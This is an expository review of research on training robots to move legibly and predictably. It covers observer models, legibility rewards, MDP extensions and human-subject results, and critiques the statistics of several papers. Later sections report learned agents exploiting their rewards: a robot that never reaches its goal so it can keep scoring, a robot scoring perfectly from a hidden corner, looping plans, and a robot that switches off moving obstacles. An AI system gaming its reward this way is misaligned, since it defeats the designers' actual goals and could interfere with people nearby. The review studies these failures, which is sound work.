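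Human answers are slow to collect. In *An Actor-Critic Approach for Legible Robot Motion Planner*, Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2020) got 573 usable answers from 15 people, who watched a robot arm reach for things in sessions of roughly 20 minutes. At that rate, collecting 10,000 answers for a training set would take about 260 sessions, or nearly 90 hours. The answers would also get worse as people got bored.

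Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by using no human data in training. Their observer is a small recurrent network that takes the last 10 positions of the robot's hand and predicts the next 20. They alternate between training the policy for around 300 steps, with a reward that can depend on the network's predictions, and training the network on the motion the policy has just produced. They hope that if such a small network can anticipate the robot, a person will be able to as well.

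The study compared three policies. The first got its extra reward only for approaching the target fast. The second also learned to keep the hand closer to the true target than to the others. The third applied the same distance rule to the *predicted* positions, so only its reward used the observer network. The 15 participants watched videos of a simulated arm and marked the target on the screen as early as they could. They were free to change their answer.

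| Extra reward for | Share of the time gone when people settled on the right target | Rated legibility (1–5) | Path length ÷ straight distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast approach | 72% | 2.90 | 2.56 |
| Actual distance | 53% | 3.80 | 3.60 |
| Predicted distance | 52% | 4.00 | 3.26 |

Both legibility rewards clearly beat fast approach (p < .001). The observer network's contribution is less clear. The second policy, which used a plain distance rule with no model of an observer's predictions, did about as well as the third, which used the network, and none of the measures that people supplied differed significantly between the two. The network's predictions may have shortened the paths, which were 27% longer than those for fast approach under the third policy and 40% longer under the second.

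The baseline was also weak. Its average path was more than two and a half times the straight distance, and four participants felt that the robot was misleading them on purpose. Beating this baseline is little evidence of how the method would compare with a well-planned, direct reach.

I would worry about the assumption too if the method were used around real people. Because the network and the policy train each other over many rounds, they could settle on a pattern that is easy for the network but means nothing to a stranger, such as a small hook to the left before every reach to the right. Participants rated the third policy easier to learn than the first (4.00 against 3.03), which is reassuring, but they gave these opinions after a few videos, and nobody tested what they had learned.

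### Estimating what people expect from what they do

Asking people to judge thousands of motions is tedious. Pagliarani and colleagues propose using evidence that people produce anyway when they teach or supervise a robot. First, collect the motions that people would choose or endorse for a known goal in a known situation, and fit a probability distribution $\hat{p}^{\,D}$ to them. Then watch people supervise the robot, and fit a second model for the probability that they let a motion run without stepping in. Multiply the two:

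$$\hat{p}(\xi \mid g, s) \propto \hat{p}^{\,D}(\xi \mid g, s) \times P(\text{no intervention} \mid \xi, g, s)$$

Here $s$ stands for the situation. In an invented example, people demonstrate a straight reach 50% of the time, a low reach 30% of the time and a high reach 20% of the time. When the robot makes these reaches, supervisors let the straight and high ones run 90% of the time but the low one only 50% of the time, perhaps because the hand comes too near the cups. The combined estimates are 58% for the straight reach, 19% for the low and 23% for the high, so the high reach now ranks above the low one.

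This estimates predictability directly, without a cost $C$. If the designer did the same for every goal, Bayes' rule would turn the results into a legibility estimate. The method is only a proposal so far, and Pagliarani and colleagues say that its estimates would still be proxy measures, which designers should check on new people and conditions. Using demonstrations also assumes that the motion a person would choose is the motion they expect from the robot, but people asked about HERB expected it to be clumsier than they were.

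The interventions are the less reliable half, because the method assumes that people who don't intervene approve of what the robot is doing. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined this assumption. Sixty people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could grab the arm and redirect it. They believed it was learning from them, but it was following a script. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of its 64 moves for half of the participants and in 25% for the rest. Within each of these halves, one group saw legible motion, one saw predictable motion and one saw motion designed to obscure the goal.

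People missed 2.8% of the competent robot's mistakes and needlessly corrected 9.8% of its good moves. They missed 11.3% of the incompetent robot's mistakes and needlessly corrected 2.0% of its good moves. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

Those rates imply that about a quarter of the incompetent robot's uncorrected moves were mistakes, compared with about 1% of the competent robot's. The paper instead reports 4% and 7% respectively, and advises designers to trust silence less when the robot is competent, which is hard to reconcile with its own miss rates. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is safer to assume that silence is least informative when the robot is incompetent and has the most to learn.

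The researchers expected people to correct a legible robot earlier and more accurately, but found no evidence of either. With the competent robot, the average correction came after 13.6 s for legible motion and 13.5 s for predictable motion. The sample was small, at ten people per condition, but the timing of the corrections suggests another possible explanation. Across the legible and predictable conditions, people let the arm cover between 84% and 96% of its path before they touched it. By then the goal is obvious however the arm got there, and people had not acted on the information that legible motion gives early. Designers therefore should not use the moment of correction to measure when an observer understood the robot.

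The timing of corrections does carry other information. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections by 120 people to learn how good each moment of a robot's motion looked to the person watching. They assumed that each moment before a correction looks a little worse than the previous one, and that the person's motion after stepping in is better than what the robot had planned. The "after" comparisons were best at recovering the goal the person wanted, while the "before" comparisons were best at predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 s. Combining the two did well at both, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

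A forecast like that is close to the second ingredient that Pagliarani and colleagues need. But it describes what people *want* from the robot, and people can dislike a motion they understand. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used their learned values to train a policy.

### Putting a person in the training loop

The most direct option is to let a real observer's behaviour set the reward. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, Busch, Grizou and colleagues (2017) gave a humanoid robot and a person a joint task. The robot reached for one of several coloured buttons, and the person had to press a button of the same colour as soon as they felt sure which one the robot was reaching for. The robot was rewarded when the pair finished quickly and correctly. They could finish early only if the person guessed early, so the robot gained by moving in a way that revealed its target.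 The reward included no legibility formula, no $C$ and no list of what people expect.

The learning method was *model-free*, meaning that it used no model of the person. It tried variations of the robot's motion and shifted toward those that scored well. Across 30 participants, the robot learned to move legibly. An earlier paper by the same group, *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions* (2015), had found the same thing in two experiments. People became better at predicting the robot early on, and the person and robot finished faster and more reliably.

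This is the cleanest evidence, because the reward depended on what people did and not on what a model predicted they would do. Using real observers also accounts for viewpoint automatically, since each person watches from wherever they are.

Busch and colleagues found that motion a robot had optimised with one person was also more legible to others. They checked this because someone who presses buttons beside a robot for half an hour may learn its habits, and the pair could then improve without the motion becoming clearer to anyone else. How far the gain carried over depended on the *policy representation*, the set of numbers that describes the motion and that training can change. The designer's choice of representation therefore partly decides whether the robot's motion becomes clearer to people in general or only to the person it trained with. For a robot with one regular user, clarity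 to that person might be enough.

The harder limit is the number of times a person has to press the button. Suppose, for illustration, that a better motion shortens the person's reaction time by 0.1 s, and that their reaction times have a standard deviation of 0.3 s. To measure the difference with a standard error of 0.05 s, the robot would have to show each of the two motions 72 times. A good optimiser spreads its trials over many variations and doesn't need to settle every comparison, but noise still limits what it can learn from each trial. The person also gets faster with practice and then slower with fatigue, and the robot may wrongly attribute these changes to its latest motion. Mixing old and new motions in random order helps to separate the effect of the motion from changes in the person.

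Asking a person is feasible for one reaching motion that a few numbers describe, but not for a large network that needs millions of training steps. Researchers training such networks tend to use an artificial observer instead. Bied and Chetouani (2020), in *Integrating an Observer in Interactive Reinforcement Learning to Learn Legible Trajectories*, borrow the set-up of interactive learning, in which an observer watches the robot and sends feedback that becomes part of the reward. Their three observers are algorithms that use different methods to estimate how likely it is that the robot is heading for its target. In five test environments, all three produced significantly more legible trajectories than standard Q-learning, which learns from the task reward alone.

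No people took part in those comparisons. An artificial observer gave the feedback during training, and a formula produced the legibility scores. The result shows that a learner can use an observer's feedback, but not whether people would find the trajectories clearer. Any error that the artificial observer shares with the scoring formula would also go unnoticed. *Improvement and Evaluation of the Policy Legibility in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses this by pairing a legibility reward with an interactive system in which users rate the trained policy.

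### Fitting the formula to a few people

Human answers go much further if they only have to set one or two numbers. In the example with the two cups, show people the first part of the detour, stop at (2, 2.5), and ask which cup the arm will take. If 81% name the right-hand cup then $b$ is about 1, and if 67% do then it is about 0.5. A hundred answers would pin $b$ down to within about 0.2, give or take. (This treats the share of people who name a cup as if it were one person's confidence. Asking for confidence ratings as well would test that.)

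The straight reach then provides a check on the cost. Suppose 85% of people name the right-hand cup at *both* stopping points. The detour implies $b \approx 1.2$ and the straight reach implies $b \approx 2.6$. No single value of $b$ fits both answers, so the error must be in $C$, the prior or the viewpoint. The test is worth running from where people will stand, and again after a few weeks, when they know the robot. People who are busy with something else, like the distracted pedestrians in the hallway, may need a separate fit.

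## Training with a legibility reward

The direct way to train for legibility is to run an observer model during training and pay the robot for the observer's confidence in its true intent, alongside the task:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{leg}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the legibility weight. The hard part is $r_{\text{leg}}$, because standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, but an observer's confidence depends on everything they have seen so far. Two arms can be in the same position and leave the observer with different beliefs because one came straight there and the other swung out first.

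### Putting the observer's belief into the state

Most robot learning problems take the form of a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Shuwa Miura and Shlomo Zilberstein extended the MDP to the *legible Markov decision problem* (L-MDP) in 2020, and to the more general *observer-aware* MDP in 2021. The general version, as described in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025), adds a list of *types*, such as the goals the robot might have, and a rule for how the observer's belief about the type changes. The reward can then depend on that belief.

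The belief rule has three steps. For each goal $\theta$, solve the ordinary task to get its Q-values. Next, assume the observer expects a robot with that goal to choose better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(Q_\theta(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q_\theta(s,a')/\tau)}$$

This is a *softmax*, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how many mistakes the observer allows for. After every action, the observer updates its belief by Bayes' rule: $b_t(\theta) \propto \pi(a_{t-1} \mid s_{t-1}, \theta)\, b_{t-1}(\theta)$.

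Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0) on a grid, with the two cups at (2, 3) and (−2, 3). It moves one square at a time, the only reward is 1 for reaching the cup, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.1$. A step forward is equally likely for either cup, so the observer still gives each a 50% chance of being the goal. A step to the right has probability 0.39 if the hand is going for the right-hand cup and 0.11 if it is going for the left, which raises the observer's belief in the right-hand cup to 78%. A second step to the right raises it to 92%. The legibility reward is minus the distance between the observer's belief and certainty in the true goal, so if that goal is the right-hand cup, the penalty falls from 0.71 to 0.31 and then to 0.11. The steps to the right don't lengthen the path, because the hand has to take them at some point anyway.

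The same framework covers explicability. It adds a type of robot that behaves at random, which represents the hypothesis "I don't understand this robot". The real robot loses reward when the observer thinks that type is likely.

To choose well, the robot must now consider both its own state and the observer's belief, which creates far more combinations. A maze of 25 by 25 squares has at most 625 positions, but 20 moves with four choices each allow about a trillion sequences, many of which leave the observer with different beliefs. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given score within a fixed number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*, which means every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. The value of a state can also jump when the belief changes slightly, so a solver cannot safely assume that similar beliefs have similar values.

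A neural network can learn a good approximation, so the designer does not need an exact solution. The network can take the observer's belief as an extra input because the belief is only one number per goal. The observer model still has to run at every training step.

### When the observer sees only part of the route

Lepers and colleagues extend the framework to an observer who sees the robot only in some places. The observer has to estimate where the robot is as well as what it is doing, and the robot can choose when to be seen.

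The main example is a maze with three possible goals in which the observer sees only one row of squares. When the true goal was on the left, the computed policy entered the visible row at the far left and returned to that square several times before going on to the goal. The nearest way into the row would have made the middle goal seem slightly more likely. In another maze, where the observer noticed the robot only half the times it appeared, the policy took a longer path through more visible squares.

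The discounted penalties that Lepers and colleagues report imply that the legible route to the left-hand goal took about 16 moves, compared with 14 for the shortest route, and that the legible route to the middle goal took about 20, compared with 12. The observers were all simulated, and a person might well wonder why the robot kept moving in and out of view.

### Replacing the belief with Q-values

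Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, avoid tracking a belief at all. Their *policy legible MDP* (PoL-MDP) scores each action on its own, using the Q-values of the possible goals:

$$r_{\text{leg}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{m \neq n} e^{-\beta\,[Q_n(s,a) - Q_m(s,a)]}}$$

Here $n$ is the true goal, the sum runs over the other possible goals $m$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the reward distinguishes between goals. The reward is close to 1 when an action is worth much more for the true goal than for any other. It depends only on the current state and action, so any standard reinforcement learning method can maximise it. This reward replaces the task reward, and the task affects training only through the Q-values.

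On the grid with the two cups and $\beta = 10$, the first step to the right earns a reward of 0.78, which equals the observer's belief because both cups are equally far from the start. The formula resembles the goal posterior from the previous section but lacks the term that compares the robot's position with where it started.

That omission matters when the start is nearer to one of the goals. Suppose the hand starts one square from the left-hand cup and three from the right-hand one, and moves away from the left-hand cup. The softmax observer would assign an 85% probability to the right-hand cup being the goal, because a robot heading for the left-hand cup would have taken it. The PoL-MDP reward for the same step is 0.50, because the hand is now equally far from both cups. The reward therefore favours places near the true goal and far from the others more than it favours revealing moves.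 In many scenes, both preferences lead to the same route. Faria's 2023 thesis, *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions*, describes a warehouse robot whose shortest route passes other items on its list, so that a colleague wonders why it did not pick them up. A PoL-MDP robot would tend to avoid those shelves.

### What PoL-MDP gained

Faria and colleagues compared the running time of PoL-MDP and L-MDP in simulated mazes of 40 to 5,625 squares, with between 3 and 10 goals. They ran each method on 250 pairs of start and goal per maze, with a limit of two hours per pair. L-MDP ran out of time on roughly 40–60% of pairs in most tests, and on 4–13% in mazes of up to 100 squares, while PoL-MDP always finished. When they varied the number of goals, each method scored better on its own measure of legibility, but the differences were not significant.

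They then showed 150 people online videos of a robot moving through a maze toward one of six coloured areas. Each person watched ten videos, all from a PoL-MDP policy or all from a policy that was optimal for the task, and stopped each video when they thought they knew the goal.

| | Legible policy | Task-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 70% |
| Average time to answer | 15.67 s | 18.22 s |
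| Confidence (1–7) | 6.08 | 5.78 |

All three differences were significant, though the analysis probably makes them look more certain than they are. The test on correct answers matches a calculation that treats all 1,500 answers as independent, but each person gave ten. The times also depend on accuracy. A wrong answer counted as the full length of the video, so the group with more right answers would have had a shorter average time even if both groups had stopped at the same moments. The gain in accuracy is still large, and it was measured with human observers, which many studies of legibility rewards lack. Faria and colleagues did not report how much longer the legible routes were.

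Legible behaviour also helped to teach another program, which used inverse reinforcement learning to infer which of six goals its teacher had. When the examples were actions from unconnected places in the maze, the learner identified the goal about 80% of the time after five examples from the legible policy, but needed seven from the optimal policy to do as well. The advantage disappeared after about 12 examples. The two policies did not differ significantly when the examples formed a continuous route, which is how people usually demonstrate a task. The test also favoured the legible policy, because the learner interpreted each action through the exponential of its Q-value, much as the legibility reward does.

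### When the observer is a teammate

PoL-MDP needs the optimal Q-values for every goal before legibility training can begin. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, object that this is difficult when several robots learn together, because the best policy for each keeps changing as the others learn. They subtract from the task reward a weighted measure of the gap between the other robots' estimated belief and the true goal. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. (In the order they print it, the divergence is infinite whenever the belief gives any chance to a wrong goal. Reversing the order avoids this and gives minus the logarithm of the belief in the true goal.)

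In their opening example, a detour saves time overall. A leader knows which of several exits the pair should meet at, and a follower has to work it out. If the leader takes the shortest route, two exits look equally likely for the first five steps, so the follower trails behind and the pair makes 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can cut across and the total is 16.

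In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) kept PoL-MDP and dealt with the changing policies by training in two stages. They first trained every robot on the task, using neural networks to estimate the Q-values. They then froze the followers' policies and trained the leader on the legibility reward, so its teammates' behaviour no longer changed while it learned to work with them.

In one simulated task, a leader and a follower had to meet at six pieces of food in an order only the leader knew. Teams with a legible leader finished significantly sooner than teams without one on five of the seven grid sizes, and about equally fast on the other two. On the larger grids, the follower identified each target roughly 8 to 17 steps earlier. In the other task, two hunters chased seven prey that moved away from them. The legible leader cut the average time from 113 steps to 90 on the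 smallest grid, but made no significant difference on the two larger ones. Faria and colleagues suggest that the legible leader spent time signalling while the prey grouped together. All the followers were programs that inferred goals using a formula from the same family as the one in the reward, so these results may not carry over to human teammates.

### Paying a bonus when a model of human belief is right

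The observer models described so far assume that the robot acts almost optimally, and none was fitted to data from people. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) first measured how people behave by having 190 people each play 30 short games on an 8 by 8 grid, with a stated goal and a computer-controlled partner. Assuming that people take the shortest path predicted only 45% of their moves. A network trained on the moves by behaviour cloning predicted 79% of the moves of people who were not in its training data.

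Yu and colleagues' belief model assumes that an observer expects the *robot* to behave as this network does, and updates the observer's belief about the robot's goal by Bayes' rule. They then trained policies by *self-play*, in which the policy practises with copies of itself. The policy earned the usual task reward, plus a bonus when the belief model inferred the right goal. The bonus was proportional to $\log \pi(a \mid s, g)$, the log-probability of the action for someone with goal $g$. This logarithm is never above zero, so anyone reproducing the method would need to add a constant to make it a bonus. They call the resulting policies explicable, but their test measured legibility, since people had to infer the goal.

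In that test, 300 new people watched between four and eight moves and guessed each player's goal from two options. They were right about 55–60% of the time for policies trained without a bonus, where chance was 50%. A bonus based on an observer who expects shortest paths improved this significantly, and the bonus based on the learned model improved it most. This is good evidence for fitting the observer to data, since the two policies trained with a bonus differed only in the observer model. It also suggests that data on how people act can help to model what they expect, at least in a simple game where the robot has the same moves as the person.

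Being understood did not automatically raise the pair's score, so Yu and colleagues tested teamwork with a separate agent that had no legibility bonus. It trained on the task reward with a simulated partner who inferred its goal and responded, so clear behaviour raised its reward only when it helped the team. In an experiment with 400 people, pairs with this agent scored significantly higher than pairs with any of four alternatives, including one trained with a partner who behaved like a person but did not infer goals.

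In simulation, the agent scored higher than the agent trained without inference when partners inferred its goal (0.77 versus 0.66), but lower when they did not (0.58 versus 0.63). A robot that relies on people reading it therefore does worse with people who are not paying attention.

### An estimator inside the training loop

Sometimes an observer needs to know a robot's location rather than its goal. In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (2026), Enriquez Fernandez and Bird trained a simulated aircraft to stay near a point on the ground while an observer estimated its position and velocity from its steering commands alone.

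The observer was an *unscented Kalman filter*, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of a moving object's state. At each step, it predicts where the aircraft will go and feeds the estimated state into the aircraft's policy to get the steering command that state should produce. It then compares this command with the actual one and corrects the estimate. The filter therefore needs a copy of the policy and a model of how the aircraft flies.

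A policy trained only on the task tends to fly in a tight circle around the point. The aircraft then banks at the same angle everywhere on the circle, so the commands are the same wherever it is. The filter can tell that the aircraft is circling, but not where on the circle it is. To fix this, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird ran the filter during training and added its accuracy to the reward:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{R_0^2}\right)\Delta t + \exp\left(-\frac{e^\top \Sigma_e\, e}{R_1^2}\right)\Delta t$$

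Here $d$ is the distance from the point, $e$ is the error in the filter's estimate, $\Sigma_e$ weights the parts of that error, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step. $R_0$ and $R_1$ set how quickly each reward decreases. Both terms have the same maximum, and the researchers adjusted the scales until the two contributed about equally.

The researchers tested each policy in 14,500 simulated flights of 200 seconds. The filter's initial estimate was typically off by 50 m in each direction. With the task-only policy, the filter's estimate drifted off by more than a set distance in 31.8% of flights. They also compared the policies after excluding those flights but keeping every flight with the other policy.

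| | Task reward only | With the filter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Median final position error, drifting task-only flights left out | 3.85 m | 1.29 m |
| Mean final position error, same comparison | 21.8 m | 12.2 m |
| Mean final position error, all flights | 274 m | 12.2 m |
| Task reward at the 80th percentile | 80.1 | 79.1 |
| Training steps | 0.49 million | 2.35 million |

The median error fell by two thirds even in the comparison that favoured the task-only policy, and the task reward fell by only about 1%. The main drawback was that training took almost five times as many steps. Each training run stopped when it reached a target for its own reward, so the extra steps were partly due to a harder target. Some of the improvement in readability could also come from the longer training. Training a task-only policy for 2.35 million steps would have tested this.

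The observer was a filter, not a person. In the example flights that Enriquez Fernandez and Bird plotted, both policies flew rough circles, and the main visible difference was that one circle was slightly off centre. A person watching the aircraft would probably see no difference, but the filter could use small variations in the commands because it had the policy's exact response to every position. Even so, the filter needed about 50 seconds of commands, or two circuits, to determine the full state. The method suits a robot whose observer is another machine with a copy of its policy. To use it for people, a designer would have to replace the filter with a model of what people notice and expect.

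### Why the robot may never finish

A robot trained with a legibility reward but no task reward can learn to communicate its goal perfectly without ever reaching it. Lepers and colleagues traced this to how the penalties add up. Their robot receives a small penalty on every move, based on how much doubt the observer still has about its goal. The penalty shrinks as the doubt does, so an endless run can have a small total penalty, and the robot gains nothing by ending it.

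Suppose the robot stands where the observer can see it, and the goal is ten hidden moves away. The robot is penalised 0.14 per move for the observer's doubt. Each extra move in view halves that penalty, and the observer's belief stays fixed while the robot is hidden. If the robot leaves at once, it loses 10 × 0.14 = 1.4. If it first makes one more move in view, it loses 0.14 + 10 × 0.07 = 0.84, and with two more it loses 0.56. If it stays in view forever, it loses 0.14 + 0.07 + 0.035 + … = 0.28. Every plan that reaches the goal loses more than that, so the best policy is to stay in view.

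Adding back a penalty for every move fixes the problem. At 0.01 per move, the total penalty for staying forever is unlimited. The best plan is now to make six more moves in view and then leave, for a total loss of about 0.46. The robot in the maze did roughly this when it returned several times to the visible square before going to its goal. Lepers and colleagues prove that if the combined reward on every move stays below some fixed negative number, then any policy that might never finish has a total reward of minus infinity, so the best policy always finishes.

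That proof assumes that later rewards count in full. Most reinforcement learning uses a discount, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ a penalty of 0.01 per move adds up to only 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, even over an endless run. The penalty worked in the mazes with this discount, but other designers would have to check that the robot can't gain more than 1 in legibility by staying.

The same thing can happen when training for predictability. In one maze, Lepers and colleagues rewarded the robot whenever the observer correctly guessed its next action. The robot went to a hidden corner and kept choosing "down". The observer thought it was somewhere else but kept guessing "down" correctly, so the robot earned a perfect score without leaving the corner. Training for explicability did not need the repair in their tests, because a robot that never finishes does not look normal.

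Positive rewards cause the problem more directly. The PoL-MDP reward is between 0 and 1 on every move, so if training episodes end when the robot reaches the goal, finishing means losing all later reward. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a robot that hovers near the right-hand cup and receives 0.9 per move gets a discounted total of 0.9/0.05 = 18. One that reaches the cup in ten moves at 0.95 each gets only 7.6. The designer can let the robot keep receiving reward at the goal, or add a task reward large enough to make finishing worthwhile. The designer can also reward *changes* in the observer's belief, as Liu and colleagues do in their method for teams. Without discounting, the changes add up to the difference between the first belief and the last, so hovering gives no further reward once the observer is sure.

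A robot can waste a lot of time on being legible, even when every plan has to reach the goal. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) generated up to 200 plans per problem for a set of standard planning problems. They scored each plan by its legibility minus a weight times its length, and chose the plan with the highest score. The table compares the chosen plan with the shortest one, averaged over ten problems of each kind.

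| Task | No cost for length | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages | 3.1× as legible, 3.2× as long | 1.4×, 1.2× | 1.1×, 1.0× |
| Stacking blocks | 2.4× as legible, 6.2× as long | 1.2×, 2.5× | 1.0×, 1.0× |
| Kitchen tasks | 1.4× as legible, 1.3× as long | 1.2×, 1.1× | 1.0×, 1.0× |

With no penalty for length, some plans for delivering packages and stacking blocks contained loops of actions that kept raising the legibility score without advancing the task. A small penalty removed most of the wasted actions from the package deliveries and kept some of the gain in legibility score. In block stacking, the same penalty still left plans two and a half times as long as necessary. Their legibility score was about a quarter higher, but no person had checked that score.

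## Training for regular and expected behaviour

Legibility rewards help people who do not know the robot's intent, while people who do know it need predictable behaviour. Training for predictable behaviour can aim for *statistical predictability*, meaning that the behaviour varies little, or for behaviour that matches what people expect. An arm that fetches the right-hand cup by the same slow spiral every time is predictable only in the statistical sense. Someone with recordings of past reaches could forecast each movement, but a newcomer who expected a straight reach would be baffled. Some training methods with "predictable" in their names are designed only for statistical predictability.

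### Measuring how much behaviour varies

*Entropy* measures uncertainty about an outcome. In bits, it is $-\sum p \log_2 p$ over the possible outcomes. Suppose a delivery robot circles a hospital ward in ten moves, and only its turn at one junction ever varies. If it turns left or right with equal probability, the junction contributes 1 bit. If it turns left 90% of the time, the junction contributes 0.47 bits, and if it always turns left, nothing. The *entropy rate* is the average per move over a long run:

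$$\bar{h} = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, H(X_0, X_1, \dots, X_T)$$

Here $X_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $H$ is the entropy of the whole sequence. The three robots have rates of 0.1, 0.047 and 0. The formula doesn't account for what observers expect, so the robot that always turns left gets the best possible rate, 0, even if everyone on the ward expects it to turn right.

*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure in a training method called Predictability-Aware RL. The policy is trained to maximise $J(\pi) - k\,\bar{h}$, where $J$ is the expected return, $\bar{h}$ is the entropy rate and $k$ is the weight given to it. If a slippery shortcut has a return of 0.80 and an entropy rate of 0.4, and a dry detour has a return of 0.75 and an entropy rate of 0, the robot should take the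 detour whenever $k$ is above 0.125.

Training needs a penalty for each step, not just for the whole run. The natural choice is *local entropy*, the uncertainty about the next state $y$ when the robot is in state $x$ and follows its policy:

$$l^\pi(x) = -\sum_y P_\pi(x,y)\,\log P_\pi(x,y)$$

The long-run average of local entropy is exactly the entropy rate. But local entropy depends on the whole policy, and the standard theory requires a penalty that depends only on the state and the action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore replace local entropy with the uncertainty that remains once the robot has chosen its action.

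Local entropy includes the randomness in the robot's choice of action, while the substitute includes only the randomness in what happens after that choice. If the ward robot tosses a coin at the junction, its local entropy is 1 bit, but the substitute is 0, because a robot that has chosen left does go left. For a slippery patch on which the robot spins 35% of the time, both are about 0.93 bits. The researchers prove that at least one policy with no random choices minimises the substitute, and that any such policy also minimises the true entropy rate. The substitute doesn't discourage random choices, which the researchers see as an advantage because the robot remains free to explore during training. A designer should then remove the remaining randomness by making the finished policy always take its average or most likely action.

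Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Train a second network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. Take the logarithm of that network's squared error as the entropy estimate for each step.
4. Estimate how much entropy each action leads to later, much as a Q-value does for reward.
5. Adjust the policy to raise the return minus $k$ times the entropy.

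### What regularity cost

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots and trained ten policies for each setting. The table gives the results when the policies choose actions without randomness. The top row is PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no entropy penalty. Entropy can be negative here because the states are continuous. A drop of 1 means the typical squared prediction error shrank by a factor of about 2.7.

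| Penalty $k$ | Ant: return | Ant: entropy rate | Walker: return | Walker: entropy rate | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,014 | 0.52 | 3,145 | 0.74 | 5,192 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 3,185 | 0.27 | 3,414 | −0.16 | 5,116 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2,634 | −0.41 | 2,279 | −0.20 | 5,342 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1,612 | −4.77 | 1,794 | −1.51 | 5,687 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1,218 | −6.44 | 1,212 | −1.98 | 4,463 | −0.97 |

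A light penalty had no measurable effect on returns, since returns within each setting varied by more than 1,000. The heaviest penalty cut the returns of the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker by about 60%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the rewards as near-optimal. The standard Ant task gives 1 point per step for staying upright. With $k = 0.5$, the Ant earned 1,218 points in an average of 986 steps. This suggests that it hardly moved, and standing still is very predictable.

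The physics in these simulations has no random element, so a perfect model would predict every step exactly. The method measured how hard the motion was for a network to learn. That would explain why, in a further comparison, a policy that makes no random choices had the highest measured entropy on two of the three robots.

The driving tests show why low entropy is a poor substitute for human expectations. On a simulated highway, cars with the entropy penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking, which most drivers would find easy to anticipate. Their reward per step fell, but their runs lasted longer, so total reward rose from 18.9 to about 21. But at a roundabout, which was the main source of uncertainty, the same kind of penalty made the car drive through at a constant high speed to leave it sooner. One such car had the lowest entropy rate in the test (−2.13) but a reward of only 18.0, compared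 with 29.3 for a slower car. Its runs were also shorter, probably because it crashed more often.

In both cases the penalty covers the whole scene, including the other cars. A robot can therefore lower its entropy by avoiding things that move unpredictably, or by stopping them. In another test, the robot learned to switch off moving obstacles before crossing the room, even though doing so slightly reduced its reward. If the obstacles were people, a designer might not want the robot to avoid them or discourage them from moving.

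### Limiting how much new information a policy uses

A driver who overtakes in heavy traffic has to keep checking where everyone is, but one who hangs back can mostly assume that the next second will be like the last. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, turned this difference into a training signal. Their policy does not act on the raw state $s$. An encoder network $\phi$ first compresses it into a short internal code $z$, and a predictor $m$ guesses the next code from the current code and action. The reward becomes

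$$\tilde{r} = r + \lambda\left[\log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) - \log \phi(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\right]$$

Training penalises the robot for information in its new observation that it had not already predicted. It adjusts the weight on this penalty, $\lambda$, until the policy keeps to a set limit on that information. Suppose the robot observes the road and the encoder gives the code for "the car ahead is close" a probability of 0.9. The observation counts as zero bits of new information if the predictor had also given that code 0.9, and as $\log_2(0.9/0.1)$, about 3.2 bits, if the predictor had given it only 0.1.

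The policy can save bits by predicting better or by staying in situations that are easier to predict. In simulated driving, policies with a tight limit on bits overtook fewer cars and stayed more than 30 m behind the car in front, because they needed more bits per observation within 15 m of another car. With 0.3 bits per observation, the Walker earned a return of 3,562 with this method, 1,978 with a method using a network with memory, and about 530 with methods that compressed each observation separately.

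The policies were also more robust to missing observations, heavier bodies and slippery floors. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that if a policy uses $C$ nats of information per episode, running it with no observations after the start loses at most $\sqrt{C/2}$ of the best possible return. Without those observations, the policy would follow a fixed plan that people could memorise. However, once $C$ reaches 2 nats (about 2.9 bits), the bound allows the entire return to be lost, and a policy using 0.3 bits per observation reaches that level after about ten observations. The researchers also acknowledge that policies using few bits will often earn less reward, and that this loss is probably unavoidable.

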